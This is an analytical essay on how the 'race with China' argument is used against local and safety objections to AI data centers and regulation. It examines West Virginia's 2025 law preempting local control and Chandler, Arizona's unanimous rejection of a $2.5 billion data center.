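# How the "race with China" argument is used against local and safety objections to building AI

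## What the race argument says and how to test its effect

The race argument is that objections to building artificial intelligence should give way because delay would let a rival country, usually China, lead in the technology. In the United States, federal officials, developers and AI companies use it against local and safety objections. Local objections come from residents and local officials who worry about water, power bills, noise, land, air quality or their lack of a say. Safety objections come from people who want governments to regulate, test or slow AI systems because the systems may cause serious harm. Between 2024 and 2026, people made the argument in council chambers, state statutes, federal orders and company letters to the White House. It is harder to tell whether the argument changed what officials did.

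### Data centers and the people who approve them

Most of the local disputes concern data centers. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a briefing for Congress, describes a data center as a facility that houses servers, storage devices and network equipment. Roughly half of its electricity runs the computers and about 40% cools them. The industry calls a data center "hyperscale" if it has at least 5,000 servers and covers at least 10,000 square feet, though some cover a million square feet or more.

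Engineers and planners usually measure these sites by power. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. A single new data center can require 100 to 1,000 MW, as much as 80,000 to 800,000 average homes, according to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). The largest AI site in operation is the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 MW for its computers alone, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that Epoch AI expects to reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. Data centers used 4.7% of American electricity in 2024, and a Department of Energy study cited by Lawson and colleagues projects 9.5% to 15.3% by 2030. Such forecasts are uncertain. Lawson and colleagues also cite an investment bank's estimate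 that only 50% to 60% of the capacity due in the next year or two will open on time.

Different offices approve different parts of this. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026) sets out how one state divides the work. The city or county controls land use and building permits. The state's air regulator must approve generators above certain emission limits, after at least 30 days of public comment. Other state offices handle new water rights and wastewater. The Public Service Commission reviews some contracts for large loads, meaning single electricity users big enough to need special grid arrangements. In a few areas, a state body called the Military Installation Development Authority controls land use instead of the city or county.

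The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) explains that siting decisions fall mostly to states and localities because a data center occupies a single site. Federal agencies have a small role and get involved over particular features, such as a nuclear reactor, an interstate gas pipeline or a site on federal land. States also issue many of the permits that federal clean air and clean water laws require.

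At the local stage, the race argument can affect the outcome only if the data center needs a rezoning, a change in what the local government lets people build on that land. Elected officials make that policy choice, and residents get a public hearing. If the zoning already allows a data center, staff in Utah check the plans against existing standards, generally without a hearing, and have no reason to consider China. The federal officials who speak most about the race therefore have little power over permits, most of which belongs to people who answer to voters living near the site.

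### The argument and its strongest form

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Leadership in AI will decide which countries hold power.
2. A rival is close enough that lost time could cost the leader its place.
3. The objection, if officials uphold it, will delay the buildout, meaning the construction of data centers, power supply and grid connections for AI and the development of the models that run on them.
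4. The delay will cost more than the harm that the objection would prevent.

The argument concludes that the objection should give way. People who use it in public tend to focus on the rivalry and say little about the delay. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. He did not say how much delay such rules would cause or what they might prevent.

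Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the most forceful case for the stakes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting and suffered 292 deaths. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

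Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this the dominance doctrine and break it into steps. AI systems take over AI research, so a small lead widens by itself. The leader turns that lead into new weapons and industrial capacity, and can then easily disarm its opponents. They document versions of these steps in the writings of Aschenbrenner, of Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, and of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The doctrine depends on the operators keeping control of what they build. People who accept the same forecast but expect to lose control think the race ends in extinction, whoever is ahead.

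Someone can also accept the stakes the race argument describes and still reject its conclusion. Hendrycks and co-authors, for example, propose that rival powers deter each other from a bid for dominance by threatening to attack the infrastructure the bid would need.

The industry's strongest statement about delay concerns electricity. In a letter to the White House, Christopher Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that China added 429 GW of power capacity in 2024 and the United States 51 GW. Lehane called the difference an "electron gap" and asked for a national target of 100 GW a year. OpenAI's public version, *Seizing the AI opportunity*, used the slogan "Electrons are the new oil." The gap is real, but those figures cover power for every purpose, and the letter doesn't estimate how much of China's new capacity serves AI. Lehane also lists several bottlenecks, none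 of which results from a town council refusing one site: equipment with lead times above two years, queues to connect to the grid, and a Midwestern transmission line that took 13 years.

If one town refuses a rezoning, the developer can try the next, and the country loses little. The argument therefore has to depend on many towns refusing, which would shrink the supply of sites. *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*, in The Regulatory Review, cites an estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed $156 billion of projects in 2025. Each town bears the noise and the strain on its water, while the whole country shares any gain in national power, so towns that decide separately may refuse more often than is best for the country. This is probably the best case a defender can make to a local council, but it supports state siting rules or payments to host towns at least as well as it supports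 any particular project.

The argument is cleverer against safety objections, because its defenders can appeal to safety too. Aschenbrenner holds that a country with a two-year lead can stop for six months at a dangerous moment to work on control and still be ahead, while a country with a two-month lead cannot. Rules that use up the lead would then make everyone less safe. But the same reasoning implies that the leader may well need to slow down. It is a reason to oppose rules that cause long delays and add little safety, but not much of a reason to oppose rules that cause little delay. It also depends on a government or company with a lead choosing to use it for caution, which no one can know in advance.

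The large AI companies all use some version of the race argument, for different ends. In their 2025 submissions to the White House, OpenAI and Google asked for relief from state AI laws. Google sought federal preemption, in which the federal government removes states' power to make rules, for laws on frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Anthropic focused more on energy, barriers to deployment and the government's capacity to test powerful systems. All three stand to gain commercially from what they asked for. This is a reason to want evidence for the argument's premises about delay, though it does not make the argument false.

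### From the "AI race" to Executive Order 14179

Talk of an AI race predates the current models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In an early one, from 2017, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan studied how the US government had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. They listed American leadership as a goal alongside peaceful use and reducing catastrophic risk. In 2018 Michael Horowitz and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that the first country to lead in AI would gain compounding advantages. That October Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies.

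Scholars have mostly resisted the phrase "arms race", and many prefer "technology race". Hatz notes that AI, unlike a weapon system, is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy.

People also began citing the race as a reason to resist rules early on. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing in April 2018 included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2023 Amodei warned senators that a pause in American AI development would hand power to adversaries. The theme was not limited to one party. Joe Biden, who also wanted safeguards, signed an order on AI infrastructure on January 14, 2025, and said in a farewell address the next day that America, not China, must lead the world in AI.

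Donald Trump revoked Biden's main AI safety order on January 20, 2025, through a general order that Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* identifies as number 14148. Three days later he issued Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He gave advisers 180 days to write an action plan and the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda. He also told agencies to identify any actions they had taken under Biden's order that conflicted with this policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them.

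The order doesn't mention China or any other rival, estimate any delay, or find that a particular safeguard had slowed American companies. It sets dominance as the goal and calls existing policies "barriers". Readers had to supply the rest of the race argument themselves. The *AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025, was more explicit. Its White House page opens with the statement that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." The Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan* reported that Trump's preamble called such dominance a "national security imperative" and that the plan told agencies to identify and repeal rules that could hinder AI, including environmental ones.

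### What the argument has to assume

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, makes the fullest attempt to test the reasoning on its own terms in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Abiri coins the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and paraphrases its motto as "win first, tidy up later." Abiri identifies three assumptions that would have to be true for the trade to be worthwhile and rejects each one, leaving aside whether "race" is the right metaphor.

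One premise of the race argument is that a burst of speed can produce a durable lead. Against this, Abiri cites Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, where the best American model's margin over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity. Efficiency gains, open publication of models and the movement of researchers between employers spread new methods fast. The evidence is good for that period, but a defender of the race argument would also cite a gap of a few months, to show that the rival is close and that time matters. The dominance doctrine also predicts a lasting lead only once AI does most AI research, so scores from 2024 and early 2025 are not a test of that prediction.

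Despite its name, Abiri's "Low Drag Assumption" is the belief that rules impose a large drag and that removing them would increase speed substantially. Against it, Abiri cites a British scheme that let financial firms try products under supervision and cut approval times by 40%, and American drug review, where the median time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These cases show that a well-run regulator is faster than a badly run one, but not that a regulator is faster than none, which is the comparison the companies have in mind. Abiri concedes that bad rules can be costly, citing American bank regulation after 2010.

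China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and a mandatory security assessment delayed the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot by about six months. This weakens the race argument's picture of China as an unregulated rival, but it also supports the argument's claim that safety rules can cause delays.

The last assumption is that reaching the frontier first protects a country more than hasty, lightly governed deployment endangers it. Abiri answers that rivals soon obtain the same capabilities, while the dangers of cyberattack, biological weapons and systems that no one controls remain. The disagreement with Aschenbrenner on this point is about how long the lead lasts. Being first may be worth a good deal of risk if the advantage lasts for years, but if it lasts only months, the country has taken on lasting risks for a brief benefit.

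Abiri wrote about safety rules, and the test changes somewhat when the objection concerns a building. Delay is easier to see, since a refused rezoning stops a project at that site. The main uncertainty is whether the country then builds less or only builds elsewhere. The possible harms from building include effects on wells, bills and noise, which a council can estimate far better than the balance of power in 2035.

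### When a security claim succeeds

Abiri observes that talk of national security turns a policy choice with several reasonable answers into a question of survival with only one. In *Security* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde offered a theory of how that happens, which treats security as something speakers do with words. A speaker presents an issue as a threat to the existence of something people value, and asks for measures outside the ordinary rules of politics. They called this a securitizing move, which becomes securitization only if the audience accepts it.

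The theory is useful because it distinguishes making the claim from winning with it. A mayor, senator or lobbyist can invoke China at every hearing to no effect. The standard for success is also demanding, because the audience must accept that the normal rules should yield. A council that approves a data center after a normal hearing, on normal grounds, has not accepted this, even if several members mentioned China.

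It is less clear who counts as the audience, and critics have long raised this problem. In a dispute over a data center, the residents, the council, the legislature and the courts may each hear the same claim and respond differently. The audience that matters in practice is the one whose consent the speaker needs, which depends on how the speaker uses the argument.

People most often use the race argument to urge officials to approve a project or vote down a bill because the country needs to move quickly. This appeal works only on officials who are free to refuse. Other speakers threaten preemption, warning a town or state that if it refuses, a higher level of government will take the decision away. This threat relies more on power than on persuasion, so officials may give in even if they think the talk of China is nonsense.

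Legislators can also write the argument into a statute's legislative findings, the opening part that states why they passed it. West Virginia's legislators did this when they barred local limits on data centers, citing competition with China in the findings. The argument's audience is then the legislature itself and, later, any judge who interprets the statute.

The argument comes closest to what Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde described when it is used to justify emergency powers. Officials who already hold such powers do not need the neighbors' consent to use them. A bill in Congress, H.R. 5927, would amend the Defense Production Act of 1950 to speed up electricity supply for "critical artificial intelligence infrastructure". Lehane suggested that agencies cite national security to shorten environmental reviews on federal land.

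The last use of the argument is to accuse opponents of serving China's interests, knowingly or not. This shifts attention from the project to the people who oppose it. Even if the accusation were true, their complaint about water or electricity bills could still be correct.

### Telling influence from accompaniment

The reasons officials give for a decision may not be the ones that led them to it. A stated reason is one an official gives for a decision. A deciding reason is one without which the official would have decided differently. Four checks help tell them apart.

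The simplest test is whether the argument appears in the official reasons (the findings, order, minutes or written decision). If it appears only in a press release or a developer's slides, the claim that it affected the decision starts out weak. Its appearance in the official reasons shows only that officials thought it worth saying.

The next question is whether other reasons were sufficient on their own, and they often were. The Regulatory Review counts 38 states with some form of tax incentive for data centers, and a state that pays developers to come has a motive to override local refusals whatever China does. Calling the race argument decisive in such a state would require evidence that money and jobs alone had failed to win the vote.

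If a council member opposed a project, heard the argument and then voted for it, that switch is better evidence of the argument's effect than speeches by people who were always in favor. Even then, the member may have switched because the developer improved the offer in the meantime, for example by reducing water use or increasing its payment to the town.

The hardest check is whether the project or rule moved faster than comparable ones. There are rough baselines for construction. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years between the start of construction and operation. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the largest sites at under two years from empty land. Neither figure covers the period before construction, when much of the argument over a permit takes place. The power source also affects speed.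 In Utah, air monitoring before construction can add about a year to a project that burns its own gas, and new grid infrastructure typically takes several years longer to build than the data center it serves. A project may therefore have moved quickly because there was already a substation nearby, rather than because of the race argument.

All four checks rely on public records, but much persuasion happens in private. An official whose vote seems unaffected by the argument may have heard it from a lobbyist months before the hearing. A lack of visible effect in the records therefore doesn't prove that the argument had no effect.

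## West Virginia, 2025: a law that ended local control of data centers

In April 2025 West Virginia's legislature passed House Bill 2014, the Power Generation and Consumption Act, at the request of Governor Patrick Morrisey, a Republican. The act put the race argument into state law, and its legislative findings name the People's Republic of China. The law takes away most of the power counties and cities had over large data centers and directs most of the new property tax away from local governments.

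### What the law changed

The law applies to any "high impact data center", which the State of West Virginia's *High Impact Data Center Program* defines as a site with at least 90 MW of computing load that goes into service on or after July 1, 2025. Counties and cities cannot apply zoning, noise, lighting or land-use rules to such a site. They also cannot require a building permit or a local license, or send an inspector. The state has preempted nearly all local authority over these sites. According to *Five Ways HB 2014 Harms Communities, Local Governments, and Schools*, a critical analysis by Allen, Bastress and O'Leary (2025), a city is left with certain taxes and service fees, and with police and fire protection.

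The law took away the counties' power to decide whether a data center belongs in a particular place, and it does not require any state official to make that decision instead. A developer must notify the state within 30 days of concluding that a project will meet the definition. If the project does meet it, the commerce secretary must certify it within 14 days. The project still needs state permits, such as one for air pollution. Developers can mark what they submit as confidential, which exempts it from the state's freedom of information law.

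The act also lets data centers run on microgrids, power plants that serve the site directly, without the Public Service Commission regulating the microgrids' rates. A 2022 law had allowed something similar for other industries, but only with renewable power, as Hogan Lovells' *West Virginia expands microgrid access for high impact data centers* explains. The 2025 act allows coal and gas.

The tax provisions caused more trouble in the legislature than the zoning ones. When a data center raises the taxable value of its land, half of the extra property tax goes to a fund for cutting the state income tax. The host county gets 30%, all 55 counties share 10%, and two state funds split the rest. Allen and colleagues estimated the effect of a hypothetical $2 billion data center in Tucker County. Under the old rules, the county commission and schools would have collected about $15.5 million a year.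 Under the new rules, the commission would get about $4.7 million and the schools would get nothing. State aid would make up much of the schools' loss, but they would still be about $1.9 million short. Allen and colleagues also argue that the diversion violates a limit on state property tax in West Virginia's constitution.

### What the findings claim

The West Virginia Legislature opened *Data Centers*, section 5B-2-21a of the state code, by declaring that China is positioning itself to lead the world in data centers and to draw data toward itself. Lawmakers found a national security interest in keeping data and computing power in the United States, and quoted Executive Order 14179 on "global AI dominance". They also called the world's densest cluster of data centers, in Loudoun County, Virginia, a "national security vulnerability" that invites cyberattack and espionage.

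The Loudoun finding is the only one of these that gives a security reason to build in West Virginia in particular. If too much of the country's computing sits in one county, spreading it out makes some sense. But two findings later, West Virginia is called the best location in the country, and the first reason listed is closeness to Washington, D.C., which Loudoun County has too. The others include low taxes, abundant energy and the "least restrictive regulatory environment in the Nation".

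The argument assumes that local control delays data centers, but lawmakers did not say in the findings that a county's zoning had stopped or slowed one, nor did they estimate how much time the country would gain if counties lost that power. They discussed China's ambitions and the state's advantages without explaining what noise ordinances had to do with either.

### What legislators talked about

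Plural Policy, which tracks state legislation, dates the bill's introduction to March 18, 2025. The House passed it on April 1, by 88 to 12 according to Walker's *House Passes Bill To Let Data Centers Operate Microgrids*. The Intelligencer's *W.Va. House Passes Morrisey's Microgrid and Data Center Bill* (2025) reports 88 to 22, which is impossible in a chamber of 100 members. The Senate passed an amended version on April 11 by 32 to 1. The next day the House approved its own changes to that version by 82 to 16, according to the West Virginia House of Delegates' *Certified Microgrid Program* (2025), and the Senate agreed, again by 32 to 1.

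The China argument came from the governor. When Morrisey introduced the bill, he said it would "help America compete with China" (News and Sentinel, 2025). At the signing on April 30, he spoke of an "arms race for computing power and superintelligence" and said that without much more coal and gas power "China will win the technological battle that will determine our future." *Morrisey signs data center/microgrid bill* (Adams, 2025) has the fullest account of the speech. But the statement he released when the bill passed, *Governor Patrick Morrisey Issues Statement on the Passage of Microgrids Legislation* (West Virginia Governor's Office, 2025), doesn't mention China. In it, the rivals are "all the states we touch", and the benefits are jobs, revenue and a lower income tax.

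Legislators' arguments were closer to the second statement. In the House, Clay Riley, a Republican delegate, compared data centers to the chemical plants that came to the state in the 1940s and 1950s, and spoke for 150,000 workers in coal, gas and power who "want to continue to power this country." Marty Gearheart, another Republican, doubted that data centers with their own power plants would do anything for household bills. In the Senate, the bill's manager, Glenn Jeffries, said "We are in a race when it comes to AI", but then talked about companies that were looking at West Virginia. Adams (2025), in *Senate amends, passes microgrid/data center bill*, also quotes Rupie Phillips, the one senator who voted no, who thought the bill would raise electricity rates and that developers could already build a microgrid and a data center without it.

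The longest recorded argument was about money. On April 8 a Senate committee spent three and a half hours on the bill, and officials from four counties objected to losing property tax. Tate reported in *Senate Committee Carves Out Microgrid Tax Revenue For Counties* that the committee then amended the bill to give the host county 30%. The full Senate raised this to 40%, but the final law returned it to 30%. None of these news summaries quotes a legislator mentioning China. Someone may well have brought it up in three hours of debate, but reporters did not present it as the main issue.

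Senate president Randy Smith, who represents Tucker County, could have stopped the bill but voted for it. At a public meeting in November 2025, Smith told constituents that it had been hard to vote for, but that "it's kind of hard on your political career to kill the governor's bill." Smith also said the governor had promised to revisit anything that needed fixing. Smith was speaking to an angry room months after the vote, so the account may be a little self-serving. It is still the only direct account of a reluctant yes vote, and the reason Smith gave was loyalty to the governor.

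### Whether the China findings did legal work

At the end of the list of findings, lawmakers wrote that the effects of data centers "transcend local borders", the claim that justifies taking the decision away from a county. If the China findings could help the state defend the law in court, they would most likely do so by supporting this claim. But the effects lawmakers named there are environmental concerns, energy consumption and regional economic growth, not national security, so the claim doesn't depend on the findings about China.

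It is also an odd argument for this law. If a data center's pollution or water use crosses a county line, the state has a good reason to regulate it, but this section of the law allows the state's development agency to write rules for data centers without requiring any.

The next section of the code, 5B-2-21b, explicitly preempts local rules. Courts have more discretion when a statute does not say whether local rules survive. In June 2026, for example, the state's Supreme Court found that the drilling company in a dispute over gas drilling in Weirton had shown "no more than an incidental overlap" of authority, according to the Weirton Daily Times' *Supreme Court rules in Weirton gas drilling case* (2026). Defenders of House Bill 2014 don't need to argue about overlap, because lawmakers listed the local powers they were removing.

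The findings therefore look mostly like rhetoric added to an economic development bill. The bill was a popular governor's priority, was tied to coal and gas jobs and an income tax cut, and passed the Senate with one vote against. It is hard to name a legislator who would have voted differently without the paragraph on China. The findings have little effect within the law itself, though they may yet help the state in a lawsuit.

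### Ridgeline

On the day the governor's bill was introduced, a Virginia company called Fundamental Data applied for a state air permit for a gas-fired power plant in Tucker County. The site is between Thomas and Davis, two small former coal and timber towns that now depend largely on tourism. Local officials did not know about the application. Residents found out from a legal notice in the newspaper while the bill was still in committee, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

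Brookings' *Will a data center be good for Thomas and Davis* (2025), a podcast episode recorded largely in the two towns, describes a 1,500 MW plant with 30 million gallons of diesel in reserve. The mayor of Davis, Alan Tomson, said it would stand less than a mile from houses in Davis and from a school in Thomas. The company has said the project, Ridgeline, could cover 10,000 acres and be among the largest data center campuses in the world. More than 400 people attended a meeting in Davis that April, in person or by video, and some of them founded an opposition group, Tucker United, the next day. Not everyone local is opposed, and the county commissioners have pointed to the tax revenue, which the county badly needs.

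Ridgeline chose Tucker County before the law was proposed, so the law did not draw it there. The company told regulators that it had signed a purchase agreement for the site on July 19, 2024, eight months before the bill and six months before the president's order. Opponents doubted this, and the state asked for proof, which the company supplied in August 2026, according to *Proposed Tucker County Data Center Developer Provides Proof Of Property Ownership* (Schulz, 2026). Brookings found that no existing ordinance would have kept the project off the site. However, the law prevented the county from writing one after it learned of the plan.

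In July 2026 Ted McGavran, who identified himself as a Fundamental Data engineer, told the city council of Belmont, North Carolina, that "we were the guys who basically wrote" House Bill 2014. McGavran lives in Belmont and was there to recommend noise rules for data centers, which West Virginia's counties can no longer adopt. Morrisey called the story a fabrication. The company said that it had played no part in drafting the bill and that McGavran did not speak for it. Coyne (2026) reports all of this in *Fundamental Data worker says company wrote WV data center law*. The shared date looks suspicious, but the only other evidence that the company helped write the bill is McGavran's statement.

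Fundamental Data used a version of the race argument itself, calling Ridgeline a "strategic investment in national and economic security" in a filing with the state's Department of Environmental Protection. The dispute over the permit, however, has been about air pollution. The department approved the permit in August 2025, treating the plant as a minor source of air pollution, a class that gets less public scrutiny. Opponents say a plant of that size cannot be a minor source, and that the company blacked out so much of its application that outsiders could not check its emissions figures. The state's Air Quality Board largely upheld the permit on February 5, 2026, as Country Roads News' *Data Center Legal Fight Continues as Opposition Group Files Appeal* reported.

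Tucker United and its allies appealed, but the courts have not ruled on either point. On August 26, 2026, the Intermediate Court of Appeals dismissed both of their cases. It held that the appeal over the final permit belonged in the state Supreme Court and that the appeal over the draft permit was moot. Coyne (2026), in *WV Intermediate Court dismisses environmental groups' challenges to Fundamental Data permit*, notes that the judges did not consider whether the permit was lawful. The groups had also tried to file in the Supreme Court, which had not accepted their filing. On August 31 they said they would go back and ask it to decide which court should hear them, according to Coyne (2026), in *Advocacy groups to ask State Supreme court to decide jurisdiction*. The permit remains valid.

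### Attempts to restore local control

At the same November 2025 meeting, Smith called local control "a big issue" and said legislators wanted to address it. Country Roads News found that no bill to do so had made real progress as the 2026 session neared its end in March. Smith did not return the paper's calls.

Legislators came to Tucker County that June for three days of meetings at a state park. McGovern's *Updates on Fundamental Data* (2026), a newsletter article from one of the groups fighting the permit, complains that data centers never came up in the official sessions. At a press conference in Davis, Democrats promised to try to restore local control in 2027, but they had few seats in either chamber. GovTech's *Some West Virginia Lawmakers Support Data Centers Amid Pushback* (2026) reported that several lawmakers defended data centers that month, saying that developers were interested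 in the region and the risks were smaller than people feared.

Laura Wakim Chapman, a Republican senator who voted for the law, wrote in *Data Centers* in July 2026 of being "blindsided" by plans for a 100 MW data center in a Wheeling neighborhood (Chapman, 2026). Tucker County had had much the same experience a year earlier.

In August the governor and legislative leaders answered the opposition with seven principles for "responsible" development, which the News and Sentinel's *WV leaders pledge ratepayer and water protections in new data center principles* (2026) describes as a companion to the 2025 act. The principles promise communities a role in the process, but Johnson (2026), in *Morrisey's data center plan promises communities a voice in the process*, found that key parts of the plan had no legal force. Aton (2026), in *West Virginia seeks to blunt data center opposition with new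 plan*, reports that the plan also drew attention to the half of the tax revenue reserved for income tax cuts. That money is probably a large part of why repeal has stalled, though no leader has said so outright. Returning the zoning power to counties would let them refuse projects that the state is counting on to pay for a tax cut, and the governor, who wants the cut, can veto a repeal bill.

Local governments can now only make requests of developers. In September 2026, after Google announced a data center in the town of Buffalo, the Putnam County Commission passed a resolution that developers should pay their full utility costs, protect water and limit noise and light. Jordan Charbonneau, a county resident whose family's land is on the proposed route of a gas pipeline, called the resolution "a good sign" but doubted it would mean anything under the state law. The pipeline would supply a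 different data center in the next county (Johnson, 2026, *Data center construction continues despite local pushback*).

### Whether anything was built faster

That data center, the Monarch campus in Mason County, is the project the law is most likely to have helped. Morrisey signed the bill near its site, and its developer, Nscale, had begun construction by September 2026. Rick Handley, the president of the county commission, who is not against data centers, said of companies like Nscale, "They can put them where they want to." But the project is older than the law. An earlier developer, Fidelis, announced it in 2023 as a $2 billion hydrogen and data center scheme.

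If the law sped up Monarch, it probably did so through its rules on power. Tate reported in *Microgrid Bill Advances In Senate, But Not Without Debate* that the microgrid planned there needed a change in state law, because the existing program allowed only renewable sources. House Bill 2014 made that change. Morrisey also based his claim about speed on power supply. He said a developer willing to generate electricity on site instead of relying on the main grid might build in 24 to 30 months rather than six to eight years. Twenty-four months from the signing is April 2027, so nobody can check that claim yet. A law with the microgrid provisions and no preemption might have done as much for Monarch.

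Ridgeline has moved more slowly than its developer, Fundamental Data, first suggested when it spoke of operating by 2028. In June 2026 the state's Department of Commerce cited the company for failing to seek certification, and the company replied that its plans were only "conceptual". The department withdrew the notice on July 1, and by late August the company still had not applied. The preemption clause refers to "certified" sites, so it may not protect Ridgeline yet, but a county ordinance passed now could be overridden within weeks.

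It is hard to tell whether the state has certified any other project, because its summary of the program names none. The statute requires the commerce secretary to keep a complete list, but even the governor and legislature are to receive it with identifying details removed where a company has asked for confidentiality.

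## Chandler, Arizona, 2025: a council that was told to approve and refused

Chandler, a Phoenix suburb of nearly 300,000 people, still had the power over land use that West Virginia's counties had lost. On December 11, 2025, its city council voted 7 to 0 to reject a $2.5 billion AI data center. Two months earlier Kyrsten Sinema, a former US senator, had warned the city that the federal government would soon take such decisions away, and had urged it to approve the project while it could still set terms.

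### The site and the proposal

Active Infrastructure, a New York developer, wanted to replace a vacant office building on 40 acres at Price and Dobson roads. Chandler's general plan, which voters approved in 2016, reserves the Price Road corridor for employers such as Intel that bring many well-paid jobs. Since December 2022 the city has also barred data centers as the main use of a site unless the council explicitly approves one. So the developer needed a rezoning, which the council was free to refuse.

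City of Chandler's *City Council regular meeting minutes December 11 2025* (2025) list a data center of 422,877 square feet, 85 feet high, with five smaller buildings for offices and research. Most news reports give about 422,000 square feet for the data center, but Axios' *Chandler's data center vote triggers national progressive praise* mistakenly gives 43,000, perhaps because two of the smaller buildings were 42,674 square feet each.

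City staff had negotiated an agreement with the developer in case the council approved the project. It required a closed-loop cooling system, which recirculates its water, and a one-inch water meter that could deliver only about 50,000 gallons a day. The developer would have to pay for its own power lines and protect the city's tax revenue against future state or federal tax breaks. It would also owe penalties if it built the offices late or if too few people worked in them.

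The planning staff still recommended denial, according to the City of Chandler's *Planning and Zoning Commission Study Session Agenda* (2025). They objected that the project didn't fit the general plan, mainly because data centers employ so few people once construction ends. Jeff Zygler, the developer's chief executive, later told the council that this one would employ 50 to 80 people. That is less than one job per 5,000 square feet, about a tenth of what the agreement required of the office buildings, which had no tenants.

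Jeff Weninger, a state representative who was running for mayor, reminded the council of a 2010 vote that allowed data centers at another site on the corridor. Its backers had promised 8,000 to 10,000 jobs. Weninger said the site now had eight data centers and about 400 jobs, and had drawn hundreds, perhaps thousands, of noise complaints.

### Sinema's warning

Sinema spoke to the city's Planning and Zoning Commission on October 15, 2025. According to Deseret News, she said Chandler could still decide how and when data centers arrived. "When federal preemption comes, we'll no longer have that privilege," she said. "It will just occur." She also said that her group, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, was working "hand in glove" with the Trump administration.

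She founded and co-chaired the coalition, which lobbies on AI's energy, manufacturing and financing. Its backers included Microsoft, Meta, ExxonMobil, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the owner of Arizona's largest utility, according to Politico's *An ex-senator walks into a zoning meeting*. She had also joined the law and lobbying firm Hogan Lovells that March, telling reporters she would not register as a lobbyist, according to the Arizona Daily Independent. The firm backed the coalition and had Active Infrastructure as a client.

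Fox Business' *Arizona city unanimously rejects AI data center after residents' outcry* (2025) reports that Kyrsten Sinema told the commission she was there for the developer. When she addressed the city council the next day, she mentioned only the coalition. Phoenix New Times' *Kyrsten Sinema is getting paid to push for a Chandler data center*, a hostile article but based on city emails, found that she had been contacting council members about the project since at least July, and probably June. None of this broke the law, because the two-year ban on lobbying by former senators does not cover cities and Chandler has no lobbyist register.

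Reports of the two appearances do not quote her mentioning China. A month earlier she had told CNN that the White House's AI plan would help the country "win the AI race against China", which she called "kind of an existential threat". In Chandler she spoke of American dominance and left listeners to infer the rival. According to the clerk's summary in the City of Chandler's *City Council regular meeting minutes October 16 2025* (2025), she told the council she was working to make American AI "globally dominant" and supported local "AI data hubs". Phoenix New Times reported that she also told the members preemption was coming soon.

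She cared about the project because of the race with China, but she mostly used the threat to urge Chandler to approve it. She also made a local argument about jobs, saying that the corridor's three call centers would close within five years and that computing power would attract companies to replace them.

The commission voted 5 to 1 to recommend approval, against the staff's advice. If the warning persuaded anyone, it was probably the commissioners in the majority, but press accounts don't give their reasons, and they had also heard the developer's promises about jobs and water. The chair, Rick Heumann, cast the only vote against. He called the preemption threat "a bunch of garbage" and told Phoenix New Times, "I don't like people coming into our city and threatening anything." He also doubted the jobs and the tax revenue.

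### What the council members said

The council was due to vote on November 13 but postponed the decision to December 11. The chamber was full for the December meeting, but Sinema did not attend. Mayor Kevin Hartke said the city had received 256 messages against the project and 10 in favor, according to Phoenix New Times' *Thumbs down*. The planning staff's slide listed "200+" against and 8 in favor.

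Hartke said the site was wrong for a data center because a data center did not match the general plan. OD Harris, who moved to reject the project, also cited the plan, along with residents' peace and health. He described "concrete boxes, humming day and night" with almost no long-term jobs. Matt Orlando objected on financial grounds. The utility did not expect to deliver full power until 2031 or 2032, and he didn't believe customers or creditors would wait. He told the developer the city could deal with noise and water, but "you can't give me a viable business case".

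Vice Mayor Christine Ellis came closest to answering the race argument. *Arizona city rejects data center after AI lobbying push* (Plautz, 2025) reports that she had long judged the project by its local benefits rather than by the national push to build AI. She recalled asking Sinema at a meeting, "what's in it for Chandler?" Angel Encinas and Jane Poston spoke more generally about the city's interests and residents' views. The minutes give no reason for Jennifer Hawkins's vote.

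Water mattered more to the residents than to the council members. Many speakers objected to a data center using water in a desert. The agreement would have allowed it an average of 48,631 gallons a day, which staff called a ceiling, and Zygler expected to use 3,000 to 5,000. The empty building was already using about a million gallons a month, or roughly 33,000 a day, for its old cooling system, so the project might well have saved water, at least until the offices filled up.

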